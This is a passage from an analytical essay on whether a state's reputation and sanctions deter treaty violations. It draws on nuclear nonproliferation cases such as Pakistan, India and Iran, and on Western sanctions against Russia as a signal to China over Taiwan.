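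Downs and Jones think the penalty is usually small in other fields too. The same state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, which they attribute to the burden of complying fluctuating for different reasons in different treaties. After a breach, they argue, other governments should therefore expect further violations only in agreements that are subject to similar pressures and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was behind on its UN dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials in each organisation cared only about payments to their own.

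By the same reasoning, a state can have different reputations with different partners. When a few Haitian security men turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone thought of reassuring Germany that NATO would still defend it, since the Germans knew they mattered more to the United States than Haiti did. Large partners therefore learn little from a breach against a small one. When a treaty protects something everyone shares, such as the climate, a breach hurts all the members, and what others learn from it depends on how much the violator valued the treaty.

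How far the damage to a state's reputation spreads can determine whether it breaks a treaty. Suppose a state would gain $5 billion by violating an agreement in one field. Its future agreements are worth $100 billion to it, including $10 billion in that field, and a breach destroys a fifth of the value of agreements with partners who now distrust it. If the state has a single reputation across all fields, it loses $20 billion. If only the one field suffers, it loses $2 billion, and the violation becomes attractive. Guzman argues that the damage spreads to other fields but weakens the less related they are. If agreements in other fields lose a fiftieth of their value, the total loss is $3.8 billion, which is still too little to deter the violation.

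*The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster 2009) adds that a government makes the decision but the state suffers the loss. A government that expects to leave office in two years has little reason to care what later governments can negotiate. If the $3.8 billion loss were spread evenly over ten years, such a government would count only $760 million of it. The same applies to dictators who fear losing power.

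Onlookers also know that governments change. Brewster's example is American treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. A successor with different views could repair the damage to the country's reputation fairly easily if foreigners blamed George W. Bush's administration, but not quickly if they blamed the wide powers that the constitution gives any president in wartime. But a government has little reason to behave well for the sake of a reputation it can hardly change.

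Blandford replies that the governments Western countries fear most, such as those of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, have had much the same decision-makers for a long time. This weakens the point about changing governments in the cases that matter most for security, though a ruler who is secure in power may still care more about the violation than about future treaties.

Violators can also limit the damage to their reputation. Morse and Pratt (2019), who studied accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel, describe how an accused government first denies the violation or calls it an accident, then plays down its seriousness or promises to obey in future. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner point out that a state may gain more coercive power from a reputation that conflicts with one for keeping treaties, so some governments may not want a clean record.

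### Evidence from a monetary treaty

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, tested whether a legal promise changes what governments do. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, a member can choose to make a permanent promise to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. The IMF can refuse credit to a member that breaks the promise, but rarely does. Simmons argues that the pressure to comply comes mostly from investors and traders, who prefer countries that keep such promises.

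Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76 per cent for the others (1,326 of 1,746). After controlling for economic conditions and other factors, she found that countries bound by the promise were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions.

Simmons examined 691 yearly observations, from 1982 to 1995, of countries that had made the promise. When violations in a country's region rose by two standard deviations, the predicted chance that it would break its own promise rose by 62 percentage points. She explains this by arguing that when many countries impose restrictions at once, investors may conclude that times are hard and learn little about any one government. She adds that investors find it expensive to punish many countries together. If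 she is right, each unpunished breach makes the next one less damaging to the state that commits it, and a sanction that kept violations rare would preserve the penalty that a loss of reputation already imposes. But neighbouring countries often suffer the same economic shocks, and her controls for trade prices, interest rates and the balance of payments may not capture them all.

The effect of the promise itself is also in doubt. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reanalysed the same data and found that governments had mostly changed their behaviour before they signed. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years beforehand. The IMF encourages members to make the promise once they have removed their restrictions, so most of those that sign were already ready to comply. When von Stein used a statistical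 model that allowed for unmeasured differences between countries, such as a commitment to liberal economic policies, the promise had little effect of its own.

Von Stein doubts that governments removed restrictions early to earn a good reputation before signing, because countries were less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed than in later years, and bringing them back would have ruined that reputation. Her result may not apply to treaties that states join reluctantly, since the IMF screened its signatories unusually carefully. But it means that widespread compliance is poor evidence that states fear for their reputations, because some of them would have behaved the same way without the treaty.

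### A breach as a sign of danger

Blandford thinks all these estimates leave out the largest loss, because they count only the agreements a violator can no longer get. When a state breaks a commitment about its security policy, such as an arms limit, other states may conclude that it is dangerous. They may form alliances against it, build up their forces, or withhold informal help such as UN votes, military bases and permission to fly over their territory. A worse bargaining position in the next treaty could be trivial compared with these responses.

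Blandford accepts that governments might respond to the weapons even without a treaty, but argues that a breach also draws attention to the danger and suggests that the state will not respect limits it had accepted. It also gives other governments a common point at which to act, because all of them can see that the state has broken the treaty. He argues, for example, that Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped hold together the alliances that formed around the United States at the start of the Cold War.

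The argument is plausible, but in historical cases like that one it is hard to separate the effect of the broken promise from the effect of the conduct that broke it. Soviet armies in central Europe would have alarmed Western governments even without an agreement. The responses also differ from a sanction because a neighbour that arms itself is protecting itself, so it has a reason to act even if nobody else does. But if the treaty was meant to prevent an arms race, this kind of punishment brings about the outcome its members wanted to avoid.

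### What a sanction adds

A state that stops trading with another for breaking an arms treaty is seldom worried that the violator will also break its trade agreements. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty, because the sender uses one field to punish conduct in another. They suggest recognising it by where the sender cuts cooperation. A government that has lost trust cuts cooperation where another breach would hurt it most, whereas a government trying to coerce cuts it where the violator would suffer most. By this test, most sanctions that hurt the sender depend on the sender's reputation and have little to do with the violator's.

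In the example above, a government with two years left in office would lose $760 million of reputation by committing a violation worth $5 billion. The expected cost of sanctions has to make up the remaining $4.24 billion. If sanctions would cost the government $20 billion while it is still in office, the chance of sanctions must be at least 21 per cent to deter it. If it had no reputation to lose, the chance would have to be at least 25 per cent. So when the violator's own loss of reputation is this small, deterrence depends almost entirely on whether others expect an enforcer to act.

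Punishing a violator may also damage its reputation further. When the accused government denies the violation, a member that gives up valuable trade to punish it shows that it believes the accusation. That evidence is weaker if the member had other reasons to want the sanction. Excluding the violator from later treaties is often a poor substitute for sanctions. Brewster points out that shutting a large polluter out of climate agreements would do more damage than the original breach, because such agreements need wide membership. She says the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

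Downs and Jones argue that governments deliberately keep treaty penalties modest because they know that complying will sometimes become unusually burdensome for them too. Under the old world trade rules, for instance, many members wanted to be free to raise tariffs temporarily when unemployment was high. A treaty that punished every lapse severely might attract fewer members. This is a good reason for leniency about a tariff that a government can later remove, but a weaker one when the violation is permanent.

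### Leaving enforcement to others

A treaty that states expect someone to enforce is a *public good* for its members, meaning all of them benefit whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose punishing one violator would prevent $60 billion of later harm, spread equally among twenty members, and would cost a lone enforcer $12 billion. Together, the members would gain five times what the sanction costs, but each would gain only $3 billion, so none would act alone. The earlier calculation for China leaves out this problem because it counts only harm to the sender.

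If all twenty shared the cost equally, each would pay $600 million for a benefit of $3 billion. Yet any one of them could save its $600 million by staying out, and would keep nearly all the benefit as long as the other nineteen took part. It could also take over their trade with the target, as Argentina did during the grain embargo of 1980. Guzman made the same point about sanctions in general, which is partly why he relies on reputation instead.

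Members may hold back from punishing even when it would do them little harm. Simmons notes that governments in the IMF hesitate to vote for a penalty because they might face one themselves later.

A large member may still act alone if it would suffer much of the harm itself. In the example, a member that expected 30 per cent of the harm would save $18 billion by spending $12 billion, and the others could leave enforcement to it. It would also benefit privately if other states took its threats more seriously in disputes unrelated to the treaty. However, evidence from military disputes suggests that a reputation carries over mainly to similar issues, so this private benefit may be small. A joint sanction probably does more for the treaty's reputation, because it gives observers less reason to think that enforcement depends on one government.

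Walentek's working paper *Instrumental or Symbolic?* models this problem as a prisoner's dilemma between two possible senders. Each loses *c* if it joins the sanction and gains *b* if the other joins, with *b* greater than *c*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 2, each gains 1 when both join. If only one joins, it loses 2 and the other gains 3. Each does better by staying out, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter neither joins.

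Two governments can cooperate if the chance that they will meet again is at least *c*/*b*, or two thirds with these numbers, because a government that stays out of a sanction now loses the other's help later. Reputation can also support cooperation among governments that have never dealt with each other, if the chance that a government knows how its partner behaved towards others is at least *c*/*b*. The more expensive the sanction is relative to its benefit, the better known each government's record must be.

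Walentek found in the updated TIES data that sanctions were more likely to be multilateral when the sender had a record of sticking to earlier ones, and when it had spent more years in the international organisation coordinating them. A government may therefore gain from imposing a sanction that hurts it, even if no potential violator is impressed, because other governments become more willing to join its later sanctions.

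The correlation has other possible explanations. A government that chooses causes with wide support will find it easier to keep its sanctions going and to find partners. Walentek describes earlier research by the political scientist Lisa Martin, who examined 99 sanctions and found more cooperation when they were more costly to the leading sender. Partners may have taken the cost as proof that the sender was serious. But a sender facing a large loss also has more reason to press others to join, and a powerful one can force them to.

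Even if the reputational explanation is right, the gain may be modest. Suppose that sticking to a sanction that costs the sender $12 billion raises its chance of finding partners next time from 40 to 60 per cent, and that having partners would save it $4 billion. The improvement is then worth $800 million for each later sanction the sender leads, or about 7 per cent of the cost of the first.

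## The record of nuclear nonproliferation sanctions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while its other members promise not to acquire any. The United States has backed that promise with sanctions of its own, sometimes against governments whose help it needed elsewhere. An AI agreement might be similar, in that few states could seriously break it and violations would be hard to reverse.

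Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might acquire them within a decade (Knox and Squassoni 2021), but only nine states have them today. His warning is a poor baseline for judging sanctions, because his own Defense Department expected only eight more states to acquire them. More than a decade before Congress passed the main sanctions laws, the department thought that cost, lack of military need and legal restrictions might stop the others.

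### Why the successes are hard to see

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have rarely stopped existing nuclear weapons programmes but have deterred other states from starting one. He dates this deterrent effect to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible and the United States began to sanction offenders regularly.

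In his theory, the threat works on states that depend on the United States for trade, aid or military protection. Suppose two states each value a bomb at 30. Under American sanctions, the dependent one would lose 100 and the more isolated one 20. If the laws raise the chance of sanctions from 0.2 to 0.6, the dependent state's expected loss rises from 20 to 60, so it decides not to seek a bomb. The isolated state's expected loss rises only from 4 to 12, so it seeks one anyway. The United States then sanctions the isolated state, which continues its program, and the sanctions appear to have failed.

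In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) reports that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once American sanctions policies were in place, and that this largely explains the decline in new weapons programmes. He studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

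Miller expanded the research in a 2018 book, with case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate the book with him in *Roundtable XI-9*. Reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann points out that by Miller's count sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases in which a programme had already begun. The failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

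The theory also explains most of the cases in which a government did back down. South Korea and Taiwan had started their nuclear programs before the laws existed and did not expect sanctions, so they changed course when they learned how serious the threat was. Iraq and, for a time, Iran had expected American sanctions but faced much broader international ones. A sanction can therefore change a violator's mind if it is more likely or harsher than the violator had assumed.

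The main weakness of Miller's evidence is the small number of cases. If half the states that might have started a programme after 1980 depended on the United States, and only two states started one, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither depended on the United States even if sanctions made no difference. With four new programmes, the chance would be one in sixteen. Miller's evidence is stronger than this calculation suggests because dependent states did start programmes before the laws, but reclassifying a few countries could still change the result.

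### Other reasons for the decline

The NPT might explain the decline instead. Fuhrmann notes that the treaty came into force only six years before the date Miller uses for the start of the sanctions era, so a before-and-after comparison could attribute the treaty's effect to the laws. Miller replies that joining the treaty and depending on the United States each reduce the odds that a state pursues the bomb when his model includes both. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty existed but the sanctions laws mostly did not. However, the treaty was still new, and several of the states that worried Washington most had not ratified it.

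Another possibility is that would-be violators could no longer buy what they needed. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales at about the same time as Congress passed its laws. Miller answers that supply controls should have held back all states, but only states aligned with the United States stopped starting programmes. This is his best reply, but it does not fully settle the matter, because he also says that America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to seven countries before 1980, and that there are no clear cases of their governments doing so afterwards. If American pressure ended those sales, a shortage of suppliers may explain some of the deterrent effect he finds.

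Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In earlier work with Jane Vaynman, he argued that if the United States had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same, and both would have lost influence over them. The two rivals therefore cooperated to stop all proliferation. A committee that advised President Johnson after China's first nuclear test also concluded that the United States could not stop proliferation without Soviet help.

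Miller's reply is mostly about which country's nuclear test changed American policy, but Soviet cooperation also affects whether sanctions deter. In the example above, if a rival power offered to replace half of what the dependent state would lose, that state's expected loss would fall from 60 to 30. That is no more than the bomb is worth to it, so the threat would no longer reliably stop it. A sender that cannot get its main rival to cooperate should expect less deterrence than the United States achieved.

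### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Pakistan was the hardest test of the American laws. The Symington amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting full international inspections, and the Glenn amendment of 1977 did much the same for reprocessing. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan because the country was secretly building an enrichment plant, and officials said the law required the cutoff.

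Cutting aid to Pakistan saved the United States money but risked its influence in a country next to Iran and Afghanistan. That risk seemed acceptable until the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the United States needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration persuaded Congress to waive the sanctions for six years, offered Pakistan a $3.2 billion aid package and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters. Officials cited the Soviet threat and argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a nuclear bomb.

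Pakistan kept working on a nuclear weapon. Coe suggests that American aid did not persuade it to stop because it expected to receive the aid anyway. The United States in effect stopped enforcing its rule against building a weapon and settled for keeping the weapon from being displayed. Bell (2023) counts the deals that kept Pakistan's arsenal "opaque" among the achievements of American nonproliferation policy.

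From 1985 another law, the Pressler amendment, made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until October 1990, when Bush's administration said it could no longer do so. More than $500 million a year in planned aid stopped, and the Pentagon held back 28 F-16s for which Pakistan had been paying. Pakistan's programme had advanced, but the Soviet army had also left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States had much less to lose by enforcing the law.

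The historian Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks exceptions like this make American policy look selective. She also cites Carter's waivers for nuclear fuel shipments to India and Washington's public silence after a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979. Miller thinks the proxy war made aid to Pakistan necessary, and that the aid did not show a lack of commitment to nonproliferation. But a sender's reputation depends less on its commitment than on what others see it do, and they saw the United States aid Pakistan while the Pakistani nuclear programme continued.

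Yet according to Miller, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1970s. Around the time of the 1990 cutoff, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. These decisions had more to do with political change at home and, in South Africa's case, the end of the Cold War than with events in Pakistan. The waiver doesn't seem to have encouraged other countries to seek nuclear weapons, and there is no good evidence that the cutoff discouraged any from doing so.

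### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. A 1994 law required the president to impose sanctions on any country without recognised nuclear status that carried out a test, and Bill Clinton cited that law when he imposed them on 13 May. The sanctions ended most aid, arms sales and government export credits, and committed the United States to opposing most international loans to India.

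Pakistan saw this happen and tested its own weapons 15 days later. Clinton had telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times to talk him out of testing, and had offered rewards for restraint. Pakistan's economy was weaker than India's and depended more on foreign loans, so it had more to fear from sanctions. But India's tests had made a Pakistani test seem far more valuable at home. Washington had also cut off most of its aid to Pakistan in 1990, so it had less aid left to threaten to withdraw.

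The sanctions did the United States little economic harm, since India and Pakistan together bought less than 1 per cent of American exports. But Pakistan was a major customer for wheat from the Pacific Northwest, and the sanctions would have stopped the export credits behind those sales. Farm-state politicians argued that American growers would lose the business to foreign competitors. The Senate voted 98–0 to exempt the credits, and Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July, less than seven weeks after Pakistan's first test. The exemption removed the part of the sanctions that would most visibly have hurt an organised group of Americans.

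Clinton waived some of the other measures in November, after both countries had announced that they would stop testing. George W. Bush lifted most of the rest on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. He said that keeping the sanctions was not in America's national security interest. His administration had already been moving to lift those on India, which it wanted as a partner. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual ban on trade with countries that do not accept full inspections.

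Other governments could conclude from this that the United States would punish a nuclear test at once, but would probably not maintain the punishment if it wanted the violator's help. Nobody can tell how many did. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006, but it had been under American sanctions for decades and had little to gain from good relations with Washington. No state that depended on the United States tested a weapon after India and Pakistan did.

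### Laws or examples

In Miller's theory, the threat of sanctions becomes credible when either Congress passes a law that commits the United States to impose them or the United States actually imposes them on someone. The reputational case for a sanction that hurts the sender holds only if imposing sanctions itself adds credibility, because a sender can pass a law without sanctioning anyone.

Miller's statistics compare the years before and after 1976, so they cannot separate the effect of the laws from the effect of US action against particular countries. Congress passed its main laws between 1976 and 1978, Washington pressured South Korea and Taiwan in the same decade, and it cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979.

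The record of enforcement gives some reason to think that the laws influenced other states more than Washington's treatment of violators did. If other states had judged Washington mainly by that treatment, the six-year waiver for Pakistan should have done visible harm. It does not seem to have done so, perhaps because the laws stayed in force for everyone else. A government in Seoul or Taipei could see that Pakistan had escaped sanctions only because the Soviet army was in neighboring Afghanistan and Congress had agreed to an exception, and it could not count on either. Washington also applied much of its earlier pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in private, so other states could learn little from it.

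Under these laws, a president who wants to spare a friendly violator can't simply do nothing. He has to ask for a waiver or certify something in public, and opponents in Congress can make this embarrassing. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller describing the laws as "automatic sanctions policies", which is an overstatement because presidents and Congress often found a way around them.

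A law also makes each sanction less informative, because other states learn little about whether the president would have chosen to impose it. They learn more when he avoids a sanction that the law requires, which fits the asymmetry that Peterson found. However, states would eventually stop expecting sanctions under a law that nobody enforced. The sanctions of 1979, 1990 and 1998 may have prevented that, even if none of them made the United States look tougher.

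The record lacks evidence from the governments that held back from seeking a bomb. Macdonald objects that Miller judges whether a threat was credible largely by whether the target complied, though a government can believe a threat and defy it anyway. Taiwan, for instance, may have continued its programme because it expected the United States to abandon Taiwan whatever it did, or thought it could keep the programme secret. Miller agrees that documents from inside these governments would have improved the book. Neither the book's critics nor its defenders in the roundtable point to a government that decided against a bomb because it had watched the United States punish another country.

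In nuclear cases, one violation can cause another even if the sender's reputation is unchanged. Miller argues that American policy hardened after the Chinese test of 1964 and the Indian test of 1974 because officials feared a domino effect, in which each new nuclear state makes its neighbours want weapons too. Pakistan's 1998 tests were mainly a response to a nuclear-armed India, not to any doubt about American resolve, and punishing India afterwards could not remove that motive. If some later violations are responses to the weapon itself, a government that expects punishment to prevent them will overestimate Δ*p*.

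The American record includes no case in which the United States accepted a large loss to impress others. Most of the penalties on Pakistan and India cost it little money. Washington gave up enforcement in the 1980s and again in 2001, when enforcement would have harmed its strategic interests. If Miller is right about deterrence, the United States deterred states with much to lose by threatening sanctions that it could usually impose without great harm to itself.

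### Punishing states that had held back

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019), Miller argues that the United States has weakened its own deterrent by punishing adversaries that had limited their nuclear programmes.

Miller gives four examples. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but harsh sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea also started a secret enrichment programme, which he says violated the spirit of the deal. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was complying.

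Libya is one of the few cases in which a potential violator openly cited the treatment of another state, in this case a broken assurance. In 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. But North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons by then and wanted to justify keeping them, so Libya's fate probably reinforced a decision that North Korea's government had already made.

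Miller recommends involving Congress more closely in such deals, so that a later government is less likely to abandon them. He also recommends making sanctions relief quick and substantial, and suggests lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons. Lifting them would increase the reward for nuclear restraint, but it could weaken the sender's threats over terrorism or human rights.

All four countries were adversaries that depended little on the United States, so the damage may be limited mostly to states that Miller's theory would not expect American sanctions to deter anyway. Iran's experience gives an ally that is considering building a bomb little reason to believe that Washington might also sanction it without cause. But the argument matters for broad international sanctions, because these can hurt adversaries enough to make them negotiate.

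### Iran

Iran had few ties to the United States after its 1979 revolution, and American sanctions alone did little to stop its nuclear programme. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in 2006, and Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, first in an interim deal in 2013 and then in a full one in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* reports one scholar's view that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour in their first two and a half years. Iran fits this pattern only if the count starts with the oil sanctions of 2012 rather than the UN sanctions of 2006.

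Trump said he left the deal because it had expiry dates and did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Leaving cost Boeing, an American company, a contract to sell Iran 80 airliners. Their list price was $16.6 billion, though airlines usually pay less. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began exceeding them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

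Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) notes that Trump's summits with Kim Jong-un in 2018 and 2019 reduced tension at first but did not halt or slow North Korea's nuclear programme. Kim had good reason to doubt that a later president would honour a deal with Trump, though he might have kept his weapons anyway.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany started the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, which restores UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. They accused Iran of serious breaches, citing its enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. They offered to delay if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. By then the three governments had little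 trade with Iran left to lose, so their decision was weak evidence of what they would give up to punish a more important partner. Russia and China, which did trade with Iran, called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions, so the cooperation between rivals that Coe considers essential had broken down.

Iran broke the deal's limits, and the snapback imposed the penalty written into the deal, as a published rule requires. But Iran broke the limits only after the United States had reimposed sanctions while Iran was complying. A state offered a similar deal could conclude either that violations bring punishment or that compliance does not prevent it. The attacks make the second conclusion more tempting, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was attacked, while North Korea has them and has not been attacked. The United States and Iran were at war in 2026, so Iran's later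 choices are not evidence of what the restored sanctions would have achieved on their own.

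## Sanctions on Russia as a signal to China over Taiwan

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed the broadest sanctions on a major economy in more than 70 years. Unlike most of the nuclear sanctions, these visibly hurt the senders. Several of their governments said the sanctions were partly meant as a signal to China. China claims Taiwan, a democracy of more than 23 million people, and has threatened to take it by force.

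On 6 April 2022 a member of Congress asked Janet Yellen, the US Treasury secretary, whether she would sanction China as willingly as she had sanctioned Russia. Bloomberg's *Yellen Says U.S. Would Use Sanctions If China Invaded Taiwan* (2022) quotes her reply that nobody should doubt America's "ability and resolve to do the same in other situations". Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, told a House hearing the same day that Washington wanted Beijing to draw "the right lessons", according to Central News Agency's *Chinese military force against Taiwan will see response* (2022).

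Europeans made similar claims. In *The return of geopolitics*, a speech she gave as British foreign secretary, Truss (2022) told China that the G7 had shown it would "prioritise security and respect for sovereignty over short-term economic gain". IP Quarterly's *Should Europe Discuss Sanctioning China Now* reports that in July Jorge Toledo, the EU's incoming ambassador in Beijing, said an invasion of Taiwan would bring "similar or even greater measures" compared with those against Russia.

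President Biden made the argument most directly when he asked what signal it would send to China about the cost of trying to take Taiwan by force if Russia and Ukraine settled and the sanctions lapsed (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan*, 2022). He was talking about keeping sanctions rather than imposing them, which fits the idea that lifting a failed sanction can look like backing down. Fumio Kishida, the Japanese prime minister, had warned in London on 5 May that someone could repeat the invasion in East Asia if the leading powers did not respond together, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Kishida also mentioned Japan's strong sanctions on Russia straight after saying that "Ukraine today may be East Asia tomorrow" (*Keynote Address by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2022).

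In these statements, the speakers name both the onlooker and the violation, which officials rarely do. But they made all of the statements after the first sanctions, when adding China to the list of reasons had no downside for them.

They also had many other reasons. In the same answer, Biden said that Putin had to pay for his barbarism, which sounds like retribution. Truss wanted to cut off the money for Russia's war and push its army out of Ukraine. In CSIS's *Deterrence First*, Gerard DiPippo describes three successive aims: deterring the invasion, destabilising the Russian economy, and degrading Russia's ability to fight. VOA reports that 61 per cent of people polled in Japan in the first days of the war wanted their government to keep up with Western sanctions. Joining Europe's sanctions was also a way for Japan to earn European help that it might one day need against China.

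*When Signals Matter* (2023) lists clarity and cost to the sender among the qualities that decide whether a signal changes behaviour. The Russia sanctions were costly, but China could read several messages in them. According to NDTV, Sherman added another at the April hearing when she said the sanctions showed Xi Jinping what might happen if he gave Putin material support.

### Europe's energy bill and the exemptions

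In 2021 Russia supplied more than 40 per cent of the EU's imported gas. The European gas price peaked in August 2022 at more than ten times its usual level before the crisis. Much of the increase came from Russia cutting deliveries, which it had begun to do before the invasion, rather than from Europe refusing to buy. Retaliation is part of the sender's cost, but Europe did not choose how large it would be. A foreign government could therefore learn more about Europe's willingness to keep sanctions under pressure than about how large a loss it would choose to bear. The EU's main economic sanctions expire every six months unless all members agree to renew them, and the members kept renewing them.

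Europe was more careful where it could choose. The EU left Russian pipeline gas out of its early sanctions. It banned most seaborne Russian crude oil only from December 2022, and let landlocked members keep buying oil by pipeline. The G7 countries also set a price cap, which allowed Western companies to ship Russian oil to other buyers if it sold at or below the cap. The aim was to reduce Russia's income without driving up the world oil price. At the Tokyo press conference, Biden admitted that American petrol prices were bad and that releasing oil from reserves had not helped enough.

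DiPippo finds this reluctance troubling. He asks how credible Western leaders' threats against China, a far more important economy, can be if they worried this much about inflation when sanctioning Russia. He argues that weak sanctions on China that also spared the senders serious harm would show a lack of resolve.

Western governments imposed harsher sanctions on Russia than they had threatened, so a mildly worded threat is not a reliable upper limit on the sanctions that may follow. Marginal Revolution's economics blog post *Under-signaling* (2022) called Yellen's warning so lukewarm that Xi should find it encouraging, but given the Russian case, he would have been unwise to take much comfort from the wording.

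But DiPippo's explanation of the gap between threat and punishment gives an invader some hope. He thinks many governments had not expected Putin to attack, had underestimated how well Ukraine would resist, and had not foreseen their own voters' outrage. Without Ukraine's resistance, they might have decided that there was nothing left to save. CSIS's *Sunk Costs*, by DiPippo and Jude Blanchette, suggests that Putin probably expected a quick victory and a response much like the one to his seizure of Crimea in 2014. If so, the mild sanctions over Crimea did encourage a later violation, though a lesson carries over most easily when the same state attacks the same country again.

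Beijing may have learned more from the exemptions than from the sanctions. Europe at first spared the Russian goods that it could least replace, and with China that list would be much longer. Even Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), who wants the EU to threaten sanctions over Taiwan, proposes that it concentrate its trade measures on finished consumer goods such as electronic gadgets to spare European industry, according to CEIAS's *Can the EU Deter China from Invading Taiwan*.

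### What Chinese officials studied

Kantchev and Wei (2024), in the Wall Street Journal report *China Is Studying Russia's Sanctions Evasion to Prepare for Taiwan Conflict*, describe the war as a case study for Beijing in getting around Western sanctions. Artemchuk (2024), citing the same report in *China explores ways to circumvent sanctions using Russia's example*, writes that China set up an interagency group in the first months after the invasion to study the sanctions and report regularly to the leadership. The group was looking for ways to soften similar measures if the United States and its allies imposed them over Taiwan.

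It reports to Vice Premier He Lifeng, and Chinese officials have met with Russia's central bank and finance ministry in Moscow, according to Lokmat Times' *China studies Russian sanctions evasion for lessons in potential Taiwan conflict*. The methods that interested them included rerouting trade and diversifying reserves, according to ANI (2024). All four accounts rely on one newspaper's reporting, so their agreement does not confirm it.

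According to a 2022 LSE article, Chinese leaders had ordered senior officials to reduce their personal exposure to Western sanctions and had begun testing how the economy would cope if supplies were interrupted. By 2024 senior Chinese leaders were mentioning the risk of sanctions more often, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It also expected China's renminbi payment networks to give Beijing more ways to limit the effect of sanctions.

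China's purchases and reserves are harder to interpret. Its reported holdings of American government bonds fell from about $1 trillion in early 2022 to less than $700 billion in late 2025, but they had been declining since 2013. In early 2026 Chinese regulators urged banks to buy fewer of these bonds, and the Communist Party's main journal published a speech in which Xi called for the renminbi to become a reserve currency. A government worried about a falling dollar might do the same. China also keeps large stocks of oil and grain, but it was storing grain on a huge scale well before 2022, and any big oil importer has reasons to store oil. DiPippo points out that much of China's five-year plan for 2021–25, adopted before the invasion, was about self-sufficiency. The sanctions probably did more to speed up these preparations than to start them.

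DiPippo and Blanchette report that Chinese analysts expect the United States to impose sanctions in a Taiwan crisis, and they infer that China's leaders expect this too. They are less sure how severe the leaders think the sanctions would be, or which allies the leaders think would join. The Jamestown Foundation's *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow*, which surveys Chinese sources on the war, warns against treating such writings as predictions of what Beijing will do.

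Demarais argues in *Hard, fast, and where it hurts* (ECFR, September 2024) that Beijing has probably not allowed for European sanctions over Taiwan. According to the Taipei Times (2024), she thinks Beijing would consider unity among 27 governments improbable, as Moscow did. If she is right, two and a half years of costly unity against Russia had not convinced Beijing that those governments would also unite against China. She cannot observe Beijing's calculations directly, though, and her argument suits European governments, which would like to believe that a firm statement from them could still change Xi's mind.

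### Three lessons that pull in different directions

China could learn from the sanctions on Russia that Western governments will accept losses to punish an invasion, which would make a threat of sanctions over Taiwan more frightening. But it could also learn that a large economy can adapt to sanctions, and that the same measures would be far more expensive to use against China.

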